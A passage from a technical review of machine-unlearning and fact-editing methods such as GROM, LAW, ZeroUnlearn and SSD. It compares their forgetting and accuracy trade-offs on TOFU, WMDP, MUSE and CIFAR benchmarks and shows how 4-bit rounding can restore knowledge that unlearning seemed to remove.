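*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects retained facts more strictly by confining the change to directions orthogonal to the sampled retained inputs. In the two-input example, it could change only the weight on the second input. Lowering the forget logit by 10 would then require changing that weight by −12.5 at an overlap of 0.60 and by −35.7 at 0.96. The output for the sampled retained input stays the same in both cases, but the larger edit does more harm to the output for any retained input that deviates from the sample.

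#### Knowledge washing

A fact editor can be used for unlearning by giving it an empty answer, such as a marker that ends the text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, object that this still writes new associations into a model of finite capacity. Their method, LAW, specifies no new answer. It makes the layer's outputs on the forget keys change as much as possible, subject to a cap on the change for ordinary text:

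maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² while ‖ΔK‖² ÷ ‖K‖² ≤ cap

K_w holds the keys of the facts to remove. K holds the keys of everything the layer stores, and the program has to estimate these from general text. The cap limits the damage the edit may do. The table below shows results for GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on CounterFact, a set of about 21,000 facts. The last column is an average over three general language tests.

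| Cap | Known facts it still answers (%) | General accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 100.0 | 51.1 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 50.6 |
| 0.2 | 12.6 | 48.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 38.5 |

LAW finds Δ by step-by-step optimisation, so it is not a pure one-shot edit. It also depends heavily on starting from MEMIT's edit. When LAW started from a random point instead, with the cap at 0.2, GPT2-XL still answered 91.6% of the facts. The objective may be the cause. Taken literally, its best solution puts all the change the cap allows into the one input direction where the forget keys stand out most, which would leave many individual facts intact.

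The largest test covered 332,036 facts from Wikipedia, of which GPT-J could originally recall 40,182. It could still recall 13.9% of those after LAW, compared with 25.4% after MEMIT. General accuracy fell from 65.6% to 63.9% with LAW and 64.4% with MEMIT. Most of the fine-tuning methods in the comparison made the model unusable at this scale.

#### ZeroUnlearn

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) multiplies the weight matrix W instead of adding to it. The new matrix is DW, where D is now a square matrix that acts on the layer's outputs. The method aims to send the forget keys to a neutral output, preserve the outputs for 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and make the new outputs for the forgotten facts perpendicular to the old ones. To guarantee the last of these, it removes the old output directions completely.

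D acts after W, so this removal applies to every input, including retained ones. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm when only a few facts are removed. Removing 50 directions from a layer with 3,000 outputs leaves at least 2,950 directions, but removing 1,000 facts could take away a third of the layer's output directions.

For larger batches, Lin and colleagues therefore switch to an additive edit with protection like AlphaEdit's. They compute it by gradient descent because solving for it directly would need an impossibly large matrix. They tested it by removing 1,000 facts from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The average probability of the original answers fell from 22.1% to zero, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.4%. With AlphaEdit, the probability fell to 1.4% and the accuracy to 15.7%. But the new method generalised better to rephrased questions,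 where the probability was 5.1%, compared with 10.2% for AlphaEdit.

An edit computed with a direct formula can still be slow. The few-fact version of ZeroUnlearn took about two and a half minutes for 10 facts and more than three hours for 1,000. Nearly all of that time went to collecting keys and values and going through the layers.

Batorski and colleagues ran GROM on ZeroUnlearn's test, which removes 50 facts. On the same Llama model, the share of prompts that still produced the original answer fell from 32.8% to 3.5% with GROM and to 27.9% with ZeroUnlearn. Accuracy on neighbouring facts hardly changed with either method. However, GROM edited only the output head in this test and left every layer below it unchanged, so the result is closer to the trivial edit with the −10,000 bias than to removing a fact from the network.

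### What GROM costs on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

The main evidence for GROM comes from three benchmarks. In TOFU, a model is fine-tuned on facts about fictitious authors and must then forget 5% or 10% of those authors. Its utility score covers the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The GROM evaluation uses the biology questions and measures utility by accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam. MUSE tests unlearning on long texts. Its News version splits BBC articles into a forget set and a retain set, and in its Books version the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan wiki about them.

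The table compares GROM with SimNPO, one of the strongest fine-tuning methods in these tests. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100. The "Keep" columns give TOFU utility, MMLU accuracy or knowledge of the retained text. The "Forget" columns give the probability of the forgotten answers, accuracy on the hazardous questions or knowledge of the forget text.

| Benchmark | Keep: untouched | Keep: GROM | Keep: SimNPO | Forget: untouched | Forget: GROM | Forget: SimNPO |
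|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% | 62 | 62 | 58 | 99 | 0 | 3 |
| TOFU, 10% | 60 | 60 | 56 | 88 | 0 | 6 |
| WMDP, biology | 65 | 55 | 44 | 73 | 29 | 25 |
| MUSE News | 54.3 | 26.4 | 39.7 | 62.9 | 24.0 | 44.8 |
| MUSE Books | 67.0 | 65.6 | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

GROM took between 12 seconds and 1.8 minutes on a single GPU. Its speed advantage over fine-tuning depends on the task. SimNPO needed 54 minutes for the Harry Potter novels but only 2.6 minutes for the smaller TOFU set, where GROM took 1.8 minutes. GROM samples a fixed number of positions regardless of the text's length, while fine-tuning goes through the whole text repeatedly.

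Batorski and colleagues rank the methods by the combined score, and GROM comes first on all five tests, but the ranking does not show the large losses in accuracy. On WMDP, GROM lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 10 points, a quarter of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The fine-tuned models did worse, and the best of them, NPO, scored 51%. But NPO also suppressed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge, and its combined score was only 0.01 below GROM's.

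The loss is worse on MUSE News, where GROM removed more than half of the model's knowledge of the articles meant to be kept. Four of the five other methods, including task arithmetic, preserved more. GROM still has the highest combined score because of the privacy measure, which tests how much a model's outputs reveal about which articles were in its training data. GROM came close to the retrained model on this measure, while SimNPO missed by a wide margin. When the combined score is recalculated without it, SimNPO beats GROM by 58.0 to 53.3.

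On TOFU, GROM's utility score stayed level even though some of the model's answers got worse. After GROM removed 5% of the authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.83 for the retained fictitious authors and from 0.93 to 0.72 for real authors. The utility score is the harmonic mean of nine figures, which gives the lowest ones the most influence, so slight rises in several figures that had started around 0.5 offset these declines. The ordinary average of the nine fell from 0.70 to 0.65. SimNPO did far more damage on the retained fictitious authors, with an overlap of 0.54, so GROM still has the better result here.

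The combined score also rewards forgetting too much. On the 5% test, GROM scores 0.79 and the retrained model 0.71. A model never trained on the authors gives the correct answers a probability of about 15%, because some are easy to guess, while GROM lowers this to zero. GROM therefore forgets more than an erasure request requires, and an unnaturally low probability could reveal which authors were removed.

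#### Why overlap matters

The forget and retain articles in MUSE News come from the same broadcaster and share much of their vocabulary. When Batorski and colleagues switched off the weighting that spares common tokens, the combined score dropped from 55.5 to 42.1 on News, but only from 76.2 to 72.4 on Books. Suppressing a word in the forgotten articles also suppresses it in the retained ones if the layer's inputs are similar.

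Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because GROM kept nearly all the retained knowledge on Books, which was meant to be the more entangled test since both texts are about the same fictional world. The retain weight was 80 for Books and only 10 for News, and the results follow the pattern of the two-input example. On Books, the heavier weight spared the retained text but left more knowledge of the novels than retraining did, 36.9 compared with 28.9. On News, GROM's score for knowledge of the text to be forgotten fell below the retrained model's 33.3. A higher retain weight might therefore have saved some of the lost knowledge on News, but with weaker forgetting. The weight has to be chosen carefully, since GROM's utility on TOFU fell to zero without any retain term.

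### Fact editors as unlearning methods

Batorski and colleagues also ran the fact editors on TOFU, giving each the same retained data as GROM so that the comparison would isolate the effect of the update rule. The probabilities are for the forgotten answers.

| Method | 5%: utility | 5%: probability (%) | 10%: utility | 10%: probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.62 | 99 | 0.60 | 88 |
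| Retrained | 0.62 | 15 | 0.59 | 12 |
| ROME | 0.57 | 31 | 0.54 | 63 |
| MEMIT | 0.53 | 31 | 0.49 | 62 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.61 | 77 | 0.50 | 44 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.51 | 20 | 0.44 | 53 |
| GROM | 0.62 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The model-editing methods reduced utility and still left the model likely to give many of the answers it was meant to forget. They work on facts with a clear subject and object, and take one key per fact, at the subject's name. A TOFU answer is a whole sentence, and GROM collects keys at every token in it. This also lets GROM work on novels and news articles, which aren't written as lists of facts.

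The editors look better on short facts that a model learned in its original training. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught models to refuse 40 questions about the real world and, separately, 20 questions about invented contracts that the models had learned through fine-tuning. The table shows how much of the correct answer Llama-2-7B still gave, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data.

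| Method | Real-world facts: forget | Real-world facts: retain | Contracts: forget | Contracts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The unedited model scored 0.82 on the real-world facts and 1.00 on the contracts. ROME and MEMIT destroyed its performance in both tests. AlphaEdit beat fine-tuning on the real-world facts but lost three quarters of the retained contract answers. That loss is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that AlphaEdit performs well in every setting. The contracts follow two common templates, so overlap between the forget and retain questions is a plausible cause of the loss.

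ROME's collapse after 40 facts also seems to contradict its moderate losses on TOFU, where it had to remove hundreds of answers. The retained data that Batorski and colleagues supplied to ROME may explain the difference. Li and colleagues used the editors from a standard toolkit, and attribute the collapse to excessive weight changes over a long series of edits.

Li and colleagues also found a simple remedy: when a model should answer "I don't know" to every forgotten question, several questions can share one edit. They joined 80 questions into 16 groups of five, each with a single refusal as its target. They scored the results by adding retain performance to 1 minus forget performance, so a useless model scores 1 and a perfect model scores 2. ROME and MEMIT rose to 1.62 and 1.63, level with AlphaEdit at 1.64 and slightly above gradient difference at 1.60. Larger groups did worse, apparently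 because the model has trouble retaining such long combined questions.

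## Measured accuracy at increasing edit sizes

Researchers raise the edit strength step by step and measure accuracy at each step, because accuracy at a single strength does not show how close an edit is to causing a collapse.

### GROM's strength sweep

Batorski and colleagues varied β on TOFU-10% with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, holding every other setting fixed. Forgetting in the table is the average of three scores, which rise towards 1 as the model's answers overlap less with the forgotten ones, as it gives those answers a lower probability, and as it completes less of them from their opening words. The last column divides the utility lost since the previous row by the forgetting gained.

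| β | Utility | Forgetting | Utility lost per 0.01 of forgetting gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.601 | 0.199 | – |
| 45 | 0.600 | 0.866 | under 0.001 |
| 65 | 0.585 | 0.906 | 0.004 |
| 90 | 0.534 | 0.937 | 0.016 |
| 130 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.067 |
| 200 | 0.127 | 0.975 | 0.152 |
| 320 | 0.069 | 0.984 | 0.064 |

Raising β to 45 produces 85% of the forgetting in the table with no measurable loss of utility. Raising it from 65 to 200 adds only 0.07 to the forgetting score and lowers utility from 0.585 to 0.127.

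Satisfying an erasure request doesn't require those last gains. The retrained model's forgetting score is 0.81, and GROM already reaches 0.82 at β = 25, with utility at 0.598. The combined score, which increases with forgetting even beyond the retrained model's level, peaks at β = 65, the value Batorski and colleagues used in their main tests. The steep part of the curve therefore lies entirely in the range where the edited model forgets more than the retrained model does.

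#### Comparison with the quadratic rule

Under the quadratic approximation, doubling an edit quadruples the rise in retain loss. Doubling β from 65 to 130 multiplied the loss of utility by about 12, from 0.016 to 0.200. That factor is unreliable because most of the 0.016 could be noise. Repeated runs at β = 65 differed by up to 0.014 in utility, and the main results give a utility of 0.60 for the same settings.

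The measured accuracy losses still don't follow the quadratic rule. Given the loss of 0.200 at β = 130, the rule predicts losses of 0.050 at β = 65 and 0.024 at β = 45. The measured losses are 0.016 and 0.001, and both gaps exceed the spread between runs. The curve is flatter than a quadratic at first and then steeper. Between β = 130 and β = 200, the loss grows 2.4 times, as the rule predicts, but between β = 200 and β = 320 it grows only 1.1 times instead of the predicted 2.6.

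Utility need not follow the loss closely. At low strengths, an edit can reduce the right word's lead over other words without changing the model's answer. At high strengths, the rule can predict a larger drop in utility than is possible. At β = 320, it would predict a drop of 1.2, twice the utility the model had before the edit.

At intermediate edit sizes, utility falls more steeply than an ordinary average would because it is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so the failure of a single ability can lower it sharply. If all nine scores start at 0.6 and one drops to 0.05, the ordinary average falls only to 0.54, but the harmonic mean falls to 0.27.

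The same averaging makes the start of the curve look flatter than it should. As on the 5% test, GROM's utility on TOFU-10% stayed level in the main results although the overlap with the correct answers fell. On TOFU-10%, the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.71 for the retained fictitious authors and from 0.80 to 0.63 for real authors.

### The same strength with different damage

Batorski and colleagues also fixed β at 65 and varied the retain weight, which sets how strongly GROM's equation preserves outputs on retained text.

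| Retain weight | Utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.979 |
| 25 | 0.295 | 0.965 |
| 50 | 0.508 | 0.943 |
| 100 | 0.585 | 0.906 |
| 200 | 0.605 | 0.841 |
| 1,600 | 0.598 | 0.367 |

The same edit strength can leave the model intact or destroy it. With no retain term, the model's answers about the retained authors had almost no overlap with the correct ones (0.003).

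Lowering the retain weight has nearly the same effect as raising β. A retain weight of 50 with β = 65 gives a forgetting score of 0.943 and a utility of 0.508, while a retain weight of 100 with β = 90 gives 0.937 and 0.534. In this test, the amount of forgetting predicts the loss of utility much better than β does.

The penalty on edit size had far less influence. When Batorski and colleagues raised it a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, utility rose only from 0.564 to 0.603 and forgetting fell from 0.918 to 0.885.

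A higher retain weight can protect the retained input even while making the edit larger. In the two-input example with an overlap of 0.96, raising the weight from 1 to 10 lengthens the edit from 11.2 to 14.9 but shrinks the change on the retained input from 3.3 to 0.5. The longer edit does less harm because it is nearly perpendicular to the retained input.

#### Which layers the edit changes

Batorski and colleagues also tested the edit on different layers, keeping β and the other settings fixed. They compared GROM's usual block of late layers with the same number of layers at the start of the network, the same number of randomly chosen layers, and a wider block. The table gives combined scores out of 100.

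| Benchmark | Layers edited | First layers | Random layers | GROM's block | Wider block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% | 5 | 49.2 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 74.0 (8 layers) |
| TOFU, 5% | 6 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 79.0 | 73.5 (12 layers) |
| MUSE News | 4 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 55.5 | 45.5 (8 layers) |
| MUSE Books | 4 | 46.5 | 71.6 | 76.3 | 72.3 (8 layers) |

On TOFU, a score of about 49 is the average of nearly complete forgetting and a utility of about zero. GROM also scores about 49 without its retain term. So an edit that works well in the last five layers of the small Llama model reduces the model's utility to about zero when applied to the first five.

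Neither β nor the number of edited layers determines the damage. The test is weaker evidence about the norm of the edit, because Batorski and colleagues matched the number of layers but not the norm, and the same β can produce an edit with a much larger norm in one layer than in another. GROM's targets also suit late layers better, because a change in an early layer passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the output. They drew the random layers only once per benchmark, so the gap between 70.5 and 49.2 may be due to chance.

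### Sweeps of other methods

Task arithmetic doesn't seem to have a range of edit sizes, as GROM does, where forgetting causes almost no loss of accuracy. Tang and colleagues searched coefficients from 0.25 to 4 on the tree classes of CIFAR-100, then separately on each of the other groups of classes. The best coefficient was always between the two ends of the range, because smaller values produced too little forgetting and larger ones did too much damage. Even the best coefficient left clear damage or incomplete forgetting.

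#### SSD's threshold

In SSD, a lower threshold α means a larger edit. Muizz and colleagues published a full sweep of α on ResNet-18. The table gives the distance to the retrained model in points, averaged over five classes, at the batch size they selected for each dataset.

| α | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.7 | 89.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 93.7 | 89.7 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 93.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
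| 10 | 93.5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 7.6 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 60.1 | 26.5 | 50.5 |

The distances of about 90 at the top occur when α is above the ceiling on the ratios, where the edit does almost nothing. Once α is low enough for the edit to work, lowering it further soon increases the distance again because the network loses retain accuracy. On CIFAR-100, lowering α from 50 to 10 adds about 5 points to the distance, and lowering it from 10 to 2 adds another 45.

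This curve is smoother than GROM's, but an average over five classes can hide the collapse of one.

SSD's other setting, λ, has much less effect on the edit. At α = 10, lowering λ from 1 to 0 lengthens the edit by at most 11%, which fits the small effect that Schoepf and colleagues found for most of λ's range.

#### UnAct's breadth

UnAct makes a larger edit when it weakens more channels or runs for more rounds. In Muizz and colleagues' widest edits, each round weakened the half of the channels that responded most strongly to the forget images. The table again shows distances to the retrained model, along with γ, the factor by which each round multiplied those channels' weights.

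| Rounds | CIFAR-10 (γ = 0.01) | CIFAR-20 (γ = 0.1) | CIFAR-100 (γ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 27.8 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 77.7 | 75.0 |

The harshest multiplier did the least damage. After 20 rounds, the ten-class network's accuracy was about 7 points from that of a retrained network, while the other two networks had lost nearly all their retain accuracy. This is likely because all three networks have the same architecture, so more classes share each channel when there are 20 or 100 of them.

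#### Counting the weights set to zero

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) measured edit size by the number of weights set to zero. They trained a mask to select which weights to remove from three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training includes a loss on retained facts, so this isn't a one-shot edit, but the method allows a direct comparison of equal-sized edits in different parts of a model.

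One task was to forget which athletes play basketball. Masking relatively few weights in the components with the strongest effect on the model's output brought accuracy on the original prompts to zero. Reaching zero took more weights in the layers that look up facts about the athlete, but only masks on those layers also removed the knowledge when the questions were multiple-choice.

In the CounterFact experiments, MMLU accuracy barely differed between the methods at any mask size, but the lookup masks preserved more of the other facts for the same amount of forgetting. The number of weights removed was therefore a poor predictor of how much the model forgot and what else it lost.

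### Repeated requests

A developer who receives one deletion request after another has to edit a model that earlier edits have already changed. Muizz and colleagues tested UnAct and SSD on five requests in a row, each for one class, without any retuning. They repeated the test with five random sets of classes. These are the average results on CIFAR-20, where forget accuracy covers all the classes requested up to that point:

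| Requests | UnAct: retain (%) | UnAct: forget (%) | SSD: retain (%) | SSD: forget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 83.7 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 46.4 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 0.4 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| 5 | 70.1 | 1.2 | 85.7 | 62.1 |

UnAct loses retain accuracy faster as unlearning requests accumulate. The second and third requests together lower it by 1.4 points, and the fifth alone lowers it by about 10. In the worst sequence, retain accuracy ends at 59.6%. Each request can weaken up to 120 of the 512 channels, so five requests can weaken all of them.

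The outcome again depends on how many classes share those channels. On CIFAR-10, UnAct's retain accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.6% over the five requests because the network had fewer remaining classes to confuse. On CIFAR-100, it fell steadily from 76.4% to 70.8%. SSD did better on CIFAR-100, with 77.1% retain accuracy and 0.5% forget accuracy after five requests.

SSD's steady 85.7% on CIFAR-20 is less impressive because the network still recognised most of the images it was supposed to have forgotten. This failure to forget is clearest on CIFAR-10, where forget accuracy was 47.7% after two requests, 63.3% after three and 76.1% after five. One would expect these figures if the network had forgotten exactly one of the requested classes and still recognised the others.

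It is unclear from the averages whether earlier classes came back or later requests failed. Later failures seem more likely, because SSD only shrinks weights and has no obvious way to restore a class. After the first request, the network gets every image of the forgotten class wrong, so those images produce large gradients. These raise the full importance of many weights, which lowers their ratios for the next class, possibly below α. The selected α was 80% of the highest possible ratio on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-20, which left little room for such a drop. On CIFAR-100, where SSD kept working, it was only 50%.

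Combining several classes in one request doesn't solve the problem. When the forget set is two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no ratio can exceed 5, so SSD with α = 8 leaves the network practically unchanged, 94.8 points from retraining. UnAct was closer, at 55.3 points, but an edit broad enough for one class is too narrow for two. Neither method had been tuned for this task.

#### How edits add up

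The damage from a series of edits depends partly on whether they move the weights in the same direction. Under the quadratic rule, five equal edits in the same direction do 25 times the damage of a single edit, because their sum is five times as long. The sum of five perpendicular edits is only √5, or about 2.2, times as long, and does five times the damage if the curvature is the same in every direction.

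Li and colleagues blame such a build-up for the collapse of ROME and MEMIT in language models. But splitting edits into batches isn't harmful in itself. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues changed 64 facts in four batches of 16, using fine-tuning with a loss on retained facts. On multiple-choice questions, the changes held up slightly better than when they made all 64 at once. Training on each batch could correct damage from the previous one, whereas a series of one-shot edits includes no training to do this.

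### Which measure predicts the damage

Strength settings are almost useless for comparing methods, and often useless for comparing two uses of the same method. For example, Batorski and colleagues set β to 65 for the small Llama model on TOFU-10%, 1,000 for a seven-billion-parameter model on TOFU-5%, and 20 when they edited only the output head.

Muizz and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by choosing each method's settings on two of the image datasets and applying them to the third. UnAct stayed within 3.5 points of retraining, while SSD differed from it by up to 32.4 points and LFSSD by up to 93.7.

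The coefficient in Unmerge has a similar problem, because the edit's length also depends on V, the weight change from training. When Tang and colleagues replaced the starting weights with zeros, V became longer. With the old coefficients, the score fell to between 0.60 and 0.83, where 1 matches retraining. Smaller coefficients brought it back to between 0.94 and 0.96.

The share of weights changed is easier to compare, but changing more weights does not always lower accuracy more. On the vision transformer, UnAct changed 9.8% of the weights and kept average retain accuracy at 91.9%, while SSD changed 6.4% and its average was 78.9%.

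A subtler flaw in the norm is that it can differ between edits that have the same effect. Many networks use units that pass on positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. An edit that halves the incoming weights has the same effect before and after this rescaling, but its norm is ten times as large afterward.

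A better measure is how much the edit changes a layer's outputs on retained data. Tang and colleagues derive an upper limit for this quantity in Unmerge:

average squared change ≤ c² × (μ₁‖F·P_r‖² + μ₂‖F‖²)

As before, c is the coefficient, F is the weight change to subtract, and P_r keeps only the part of an input along the main retain directions. The factor μ₁ is the average squared strength of the retained inputs along their strongest direction, and μ₂ is the same average along the strongest direction that P_r removes.

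Suppose μ₁ is 100, μ₂ is 1, and both c and the norm of F are 1. The limit is 2 if ‖F·P_r‖ is 0.1 and 26 if it is 0.5. Doubling c in the first case raises the limit only to 8, so a larger edit with little overlap can be safer than a smaller one with a lot of overlap.

Unmerge's results support this emphasis on overlap. With c retuned each time, the overlap penalty alone scored higher than the size penalty alone in all six cases. In the most extreme case, the scores were 0.96 and 0.50, respectively.

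GROM's retain weight controls the same quantity, ‖PX_r‖² in its equation, and changing that weight at a fixed β took utility from zero to its full value. The evidence is indirect because these experiments varied the settings and penalties. A stricter test would compute the norm, the share of weights changed and the change in retained outputs for the same set of edits, to see which best predicts the accuracy lost. The change in outputs is also measured only at a chosen layer and on a sample of retained examples, so it can miss damage that builds up across layers or affects abilities missing from the sample.

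## Why edits that are too small can leave the data recoverable

An edit that barely changes the weights usually preserves accuracy, but it may change a model's answers without removing the information behind them. The clearest evidence is that rounding the weights can bring back text that unlearning seemed to have removed.

### How rounding can undo an edit

Developers often store a language model's weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. This is quantization. A simple version rounds each weight in a group to the nearest multiple of a fixed step:

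step = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits per weight. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits. The table shows two possible edits to one invented weight from that group.

| | Full precision | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.3 |
| After adding 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.338 | 0.3 |
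| After adding 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.363 | 0.4 |

Rounding to 4 bits erases the smaller edit. The larger one survives because it moves the weight past 0.35, where rounding switches from 0.3 to 0.4. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that a change of less than half a step often leaves the rounded value unchanged. If the starting weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of 0.02 has a 20% chance of altering the 4-bit value.

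Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearning by fine-tuning is prone to this problem because it changes the weights so little. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is at most 0.00001 in three common benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on retained data also keeps the model close to its old behaviour. After rounding, the original and unlearned models may have nearly the same weights.

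This explanation is probably incomplete, and it is less convincing than the measurements. In the example, the 20% of weights that change would each move by a full step, five times the intended 0.02, so the average change would still be 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues tested six fine-tuning methods on MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter novels. The methods that protected utility left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. One of them, which combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing outputs on retained text, cut the recitation score for the novels from 99.8 to 13.0. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6, not far below the original model's 85.3 after the same rounding. At 8 bits, the score was 12.4. On the news articles, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit rounding errors brought back about as much as simple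 rounding did.

Rounding also reversed some of the damage from unlearning. On the news articles, one method had lowered the score for knowledge of the retained text from 55.2 to 38.6. Rounding to 4 bits raised it to 48.2, the same score as the original model rounded to 4 bits. Rounding did not undo gradient ascent without any protection for retained data, but only because that method had already destroyed the model.

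Zhang and colleagues propose taking larger training steps, but only in the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. This made forgetting much more resistant to rounding but reduced accuracy. On the novels, one method's recitation score stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding, instead of rising to 17.9 as it had before, but the model's score on general factual questions dropped from 6.7 to zero even before rounding. With the three other methods, the model's score for knowledge of the retained text fell by between 1.5 and 10.9 points.

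### GROM after 4-bit rounding

Batorski and colleagues repeated the rounding test with GROM and the fine-tuning method SimNPO. These are the scores on MUSE Books:

| Model | Reciting the novels: full precision | Reciting the novels: 4 bits | Retained knowledge: full precision | Retained knowledge: 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 99.6 | 94.5 | 67.0 | 50.6 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 62.1 |
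| SimNPO | 0.0 | 72.5 | 48.3 | 52.4 |
| GROM | 2.4 | 2.9 | 65.6 | 45.1 |

At full precision, SimNPO appeared to have stopped the recitation completely, but rounding the weights restored most of it. Rounding hardly changed GROM's score. A plausible reason is that GROM concentrates its change in four layers, whereas fine-tuning can spread small adjustments over many more weights.

Rounding lowers utility even in unedited models. Retained knowledge fell by 16.4 points in the untouched model and 12.4 in the retrained model, but by 20.5 with GROM. It rose by 4.1 points with SimNPO, which contradicts the GROM paper's statement that utility falls for every method but fits the earlier finding that rounding can undo damage along with forgetting. At 4 bits, GROM therefore scores lower than SimNPO on the retained text, although rounding also restored the SimNPO model's knowledge of the novels.

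The test supports the conclusion that rounding does not reverse GROM's edit, but not Batorski and colleagues' broader conclusion that GROM removes the content instead of hiding it. At 4 bits, GROM's model still answers questions about the novels better than the retrained model, scoring 29.4 compared with 24.5. An edit can also survive rounding without removing anything from the hidden layers. For example, the trivial edit that sets one class's bias to −10,000 is far too large for rounding to undo, but it leaves everything before the classifier's final layer intact.

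### What remains inside image classifiers

Muizz and colleagues found that this edit, which in effect masks one output, closely matched retraining on CIFAR-10. It came within 0.25 points of retraining on CIFAR-20 and 0.33 points on CIFAR-100, closer than their own method, UnAct.

To look beyond the outputs, they trained a linear probe to detect the forgotten class from the features entering the network's last layer. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random image of the forgotten class above a random image of another class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score was about 0.98 or higher after every edit, almost the same as in the unedited networks.

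However, the probe also scored between 0.956 and 0.977 on the retrained networks, which had never seen the class. Features that distinguish trucks from airplanes can evidently separate ships too, so a high probe score doesn't prove that an edited network kept information from the forgotten data. Relearning is a better test, because the edited networks relearned the class from a few images much faster than the retrained networks learned it.

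A network that has lost the label "ship" must still give each ship image another label, so another check compared these wrong labels with the retrained network's. On CIFAR-10, the masked network chose the same wrong label as the retrained one for 62.4% of forget images, SSD for 65.5% and UnAct for only 31.4%. UnAct reaches further into the network than the mask, but that did not make its behaviour more like retraining.

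Hatami and colleagues looked at hidden layers when they tested DAMP, their projection edit. They define a selectivity score for each layer:

selectivity = fall in the probe's AUROC for the forgotten classes − fall in a probe's accuracy on the retained classes

Selectivity is the fall in AUROC minus the fall in retained accuracy, so falls of 9 and 2 points give a selectivity of 7 points. A mask on the outputs scores zero because it changes no hidden layer. Most existing methods had low or negative selectivity in a five-layer CIFAR-10 classifier edited to forget cats and dogs, while DAMP came closer to retraining.

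They also compared how differently the network's deepest layer responds to each pair of classes. When used to make the network forget frogs, several methods left frogs too distinct from the other animals, and others distorted the differences between the retained classes. DAMP again came closer to the retrained network.

Several of the other methods pushed the forgotten class's bias far below zero, much as the trivial edit does. Retraining without the class also lowers its bias, so a low bias alone doesn't show that a method is hiding the class. DAMP doesn't change the biases, and applying the retrained model's bias shift to its network didn't affect accuracy.

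This is the best evidence that a one-shot edit can change more than the output, but it comes mainly from one small network, and the results are plotted rather than given as numbers. The comparison also favours DAMP because DAMP removes differences between class averages, which a linear probe can easily use. DAMP showed no advantage under attacks on the outputs. When the researchers altered images to mislead the networks, DAMP and a simple mask both had zero forget accuracy, and their retain accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points.

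### Checking the deletion of a single record

Deleting one record is harder to verify than deleting a whole class. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, released in November 2026, examines whether a test can detect a deletion that definitely took place. The researchers trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of pets and aircraft, leaving out individual photographs, and looked for signs of each omission.

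Many of these exact deletions went undetected. In one test, 7.8% showed up only when the researchers looked beyond the feature directions the classifier uses. For example, the test didn't detect the omission of one English cocker spaniel photograph in the 36 directions the pet classifier uses, but did detect it in 256. It missed the omission of an American bulldog photograph no matter how many directions the researchers checked. Each example relies on a single model trained without the photograph, so these cases illustrate the problem but can't show how often it would recur for that animal.

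A simpler task gives a clearer comparison of unlearning methods. A small network learns a list of color–shape pairs, such as "red circle", and generates each about equally often. After retraining without one pair, the network almost never generates it. The test flags a deletion if the requested pair is unusually rare in a sample of outputs. These are the results with 16 pairs and 60 outputs:

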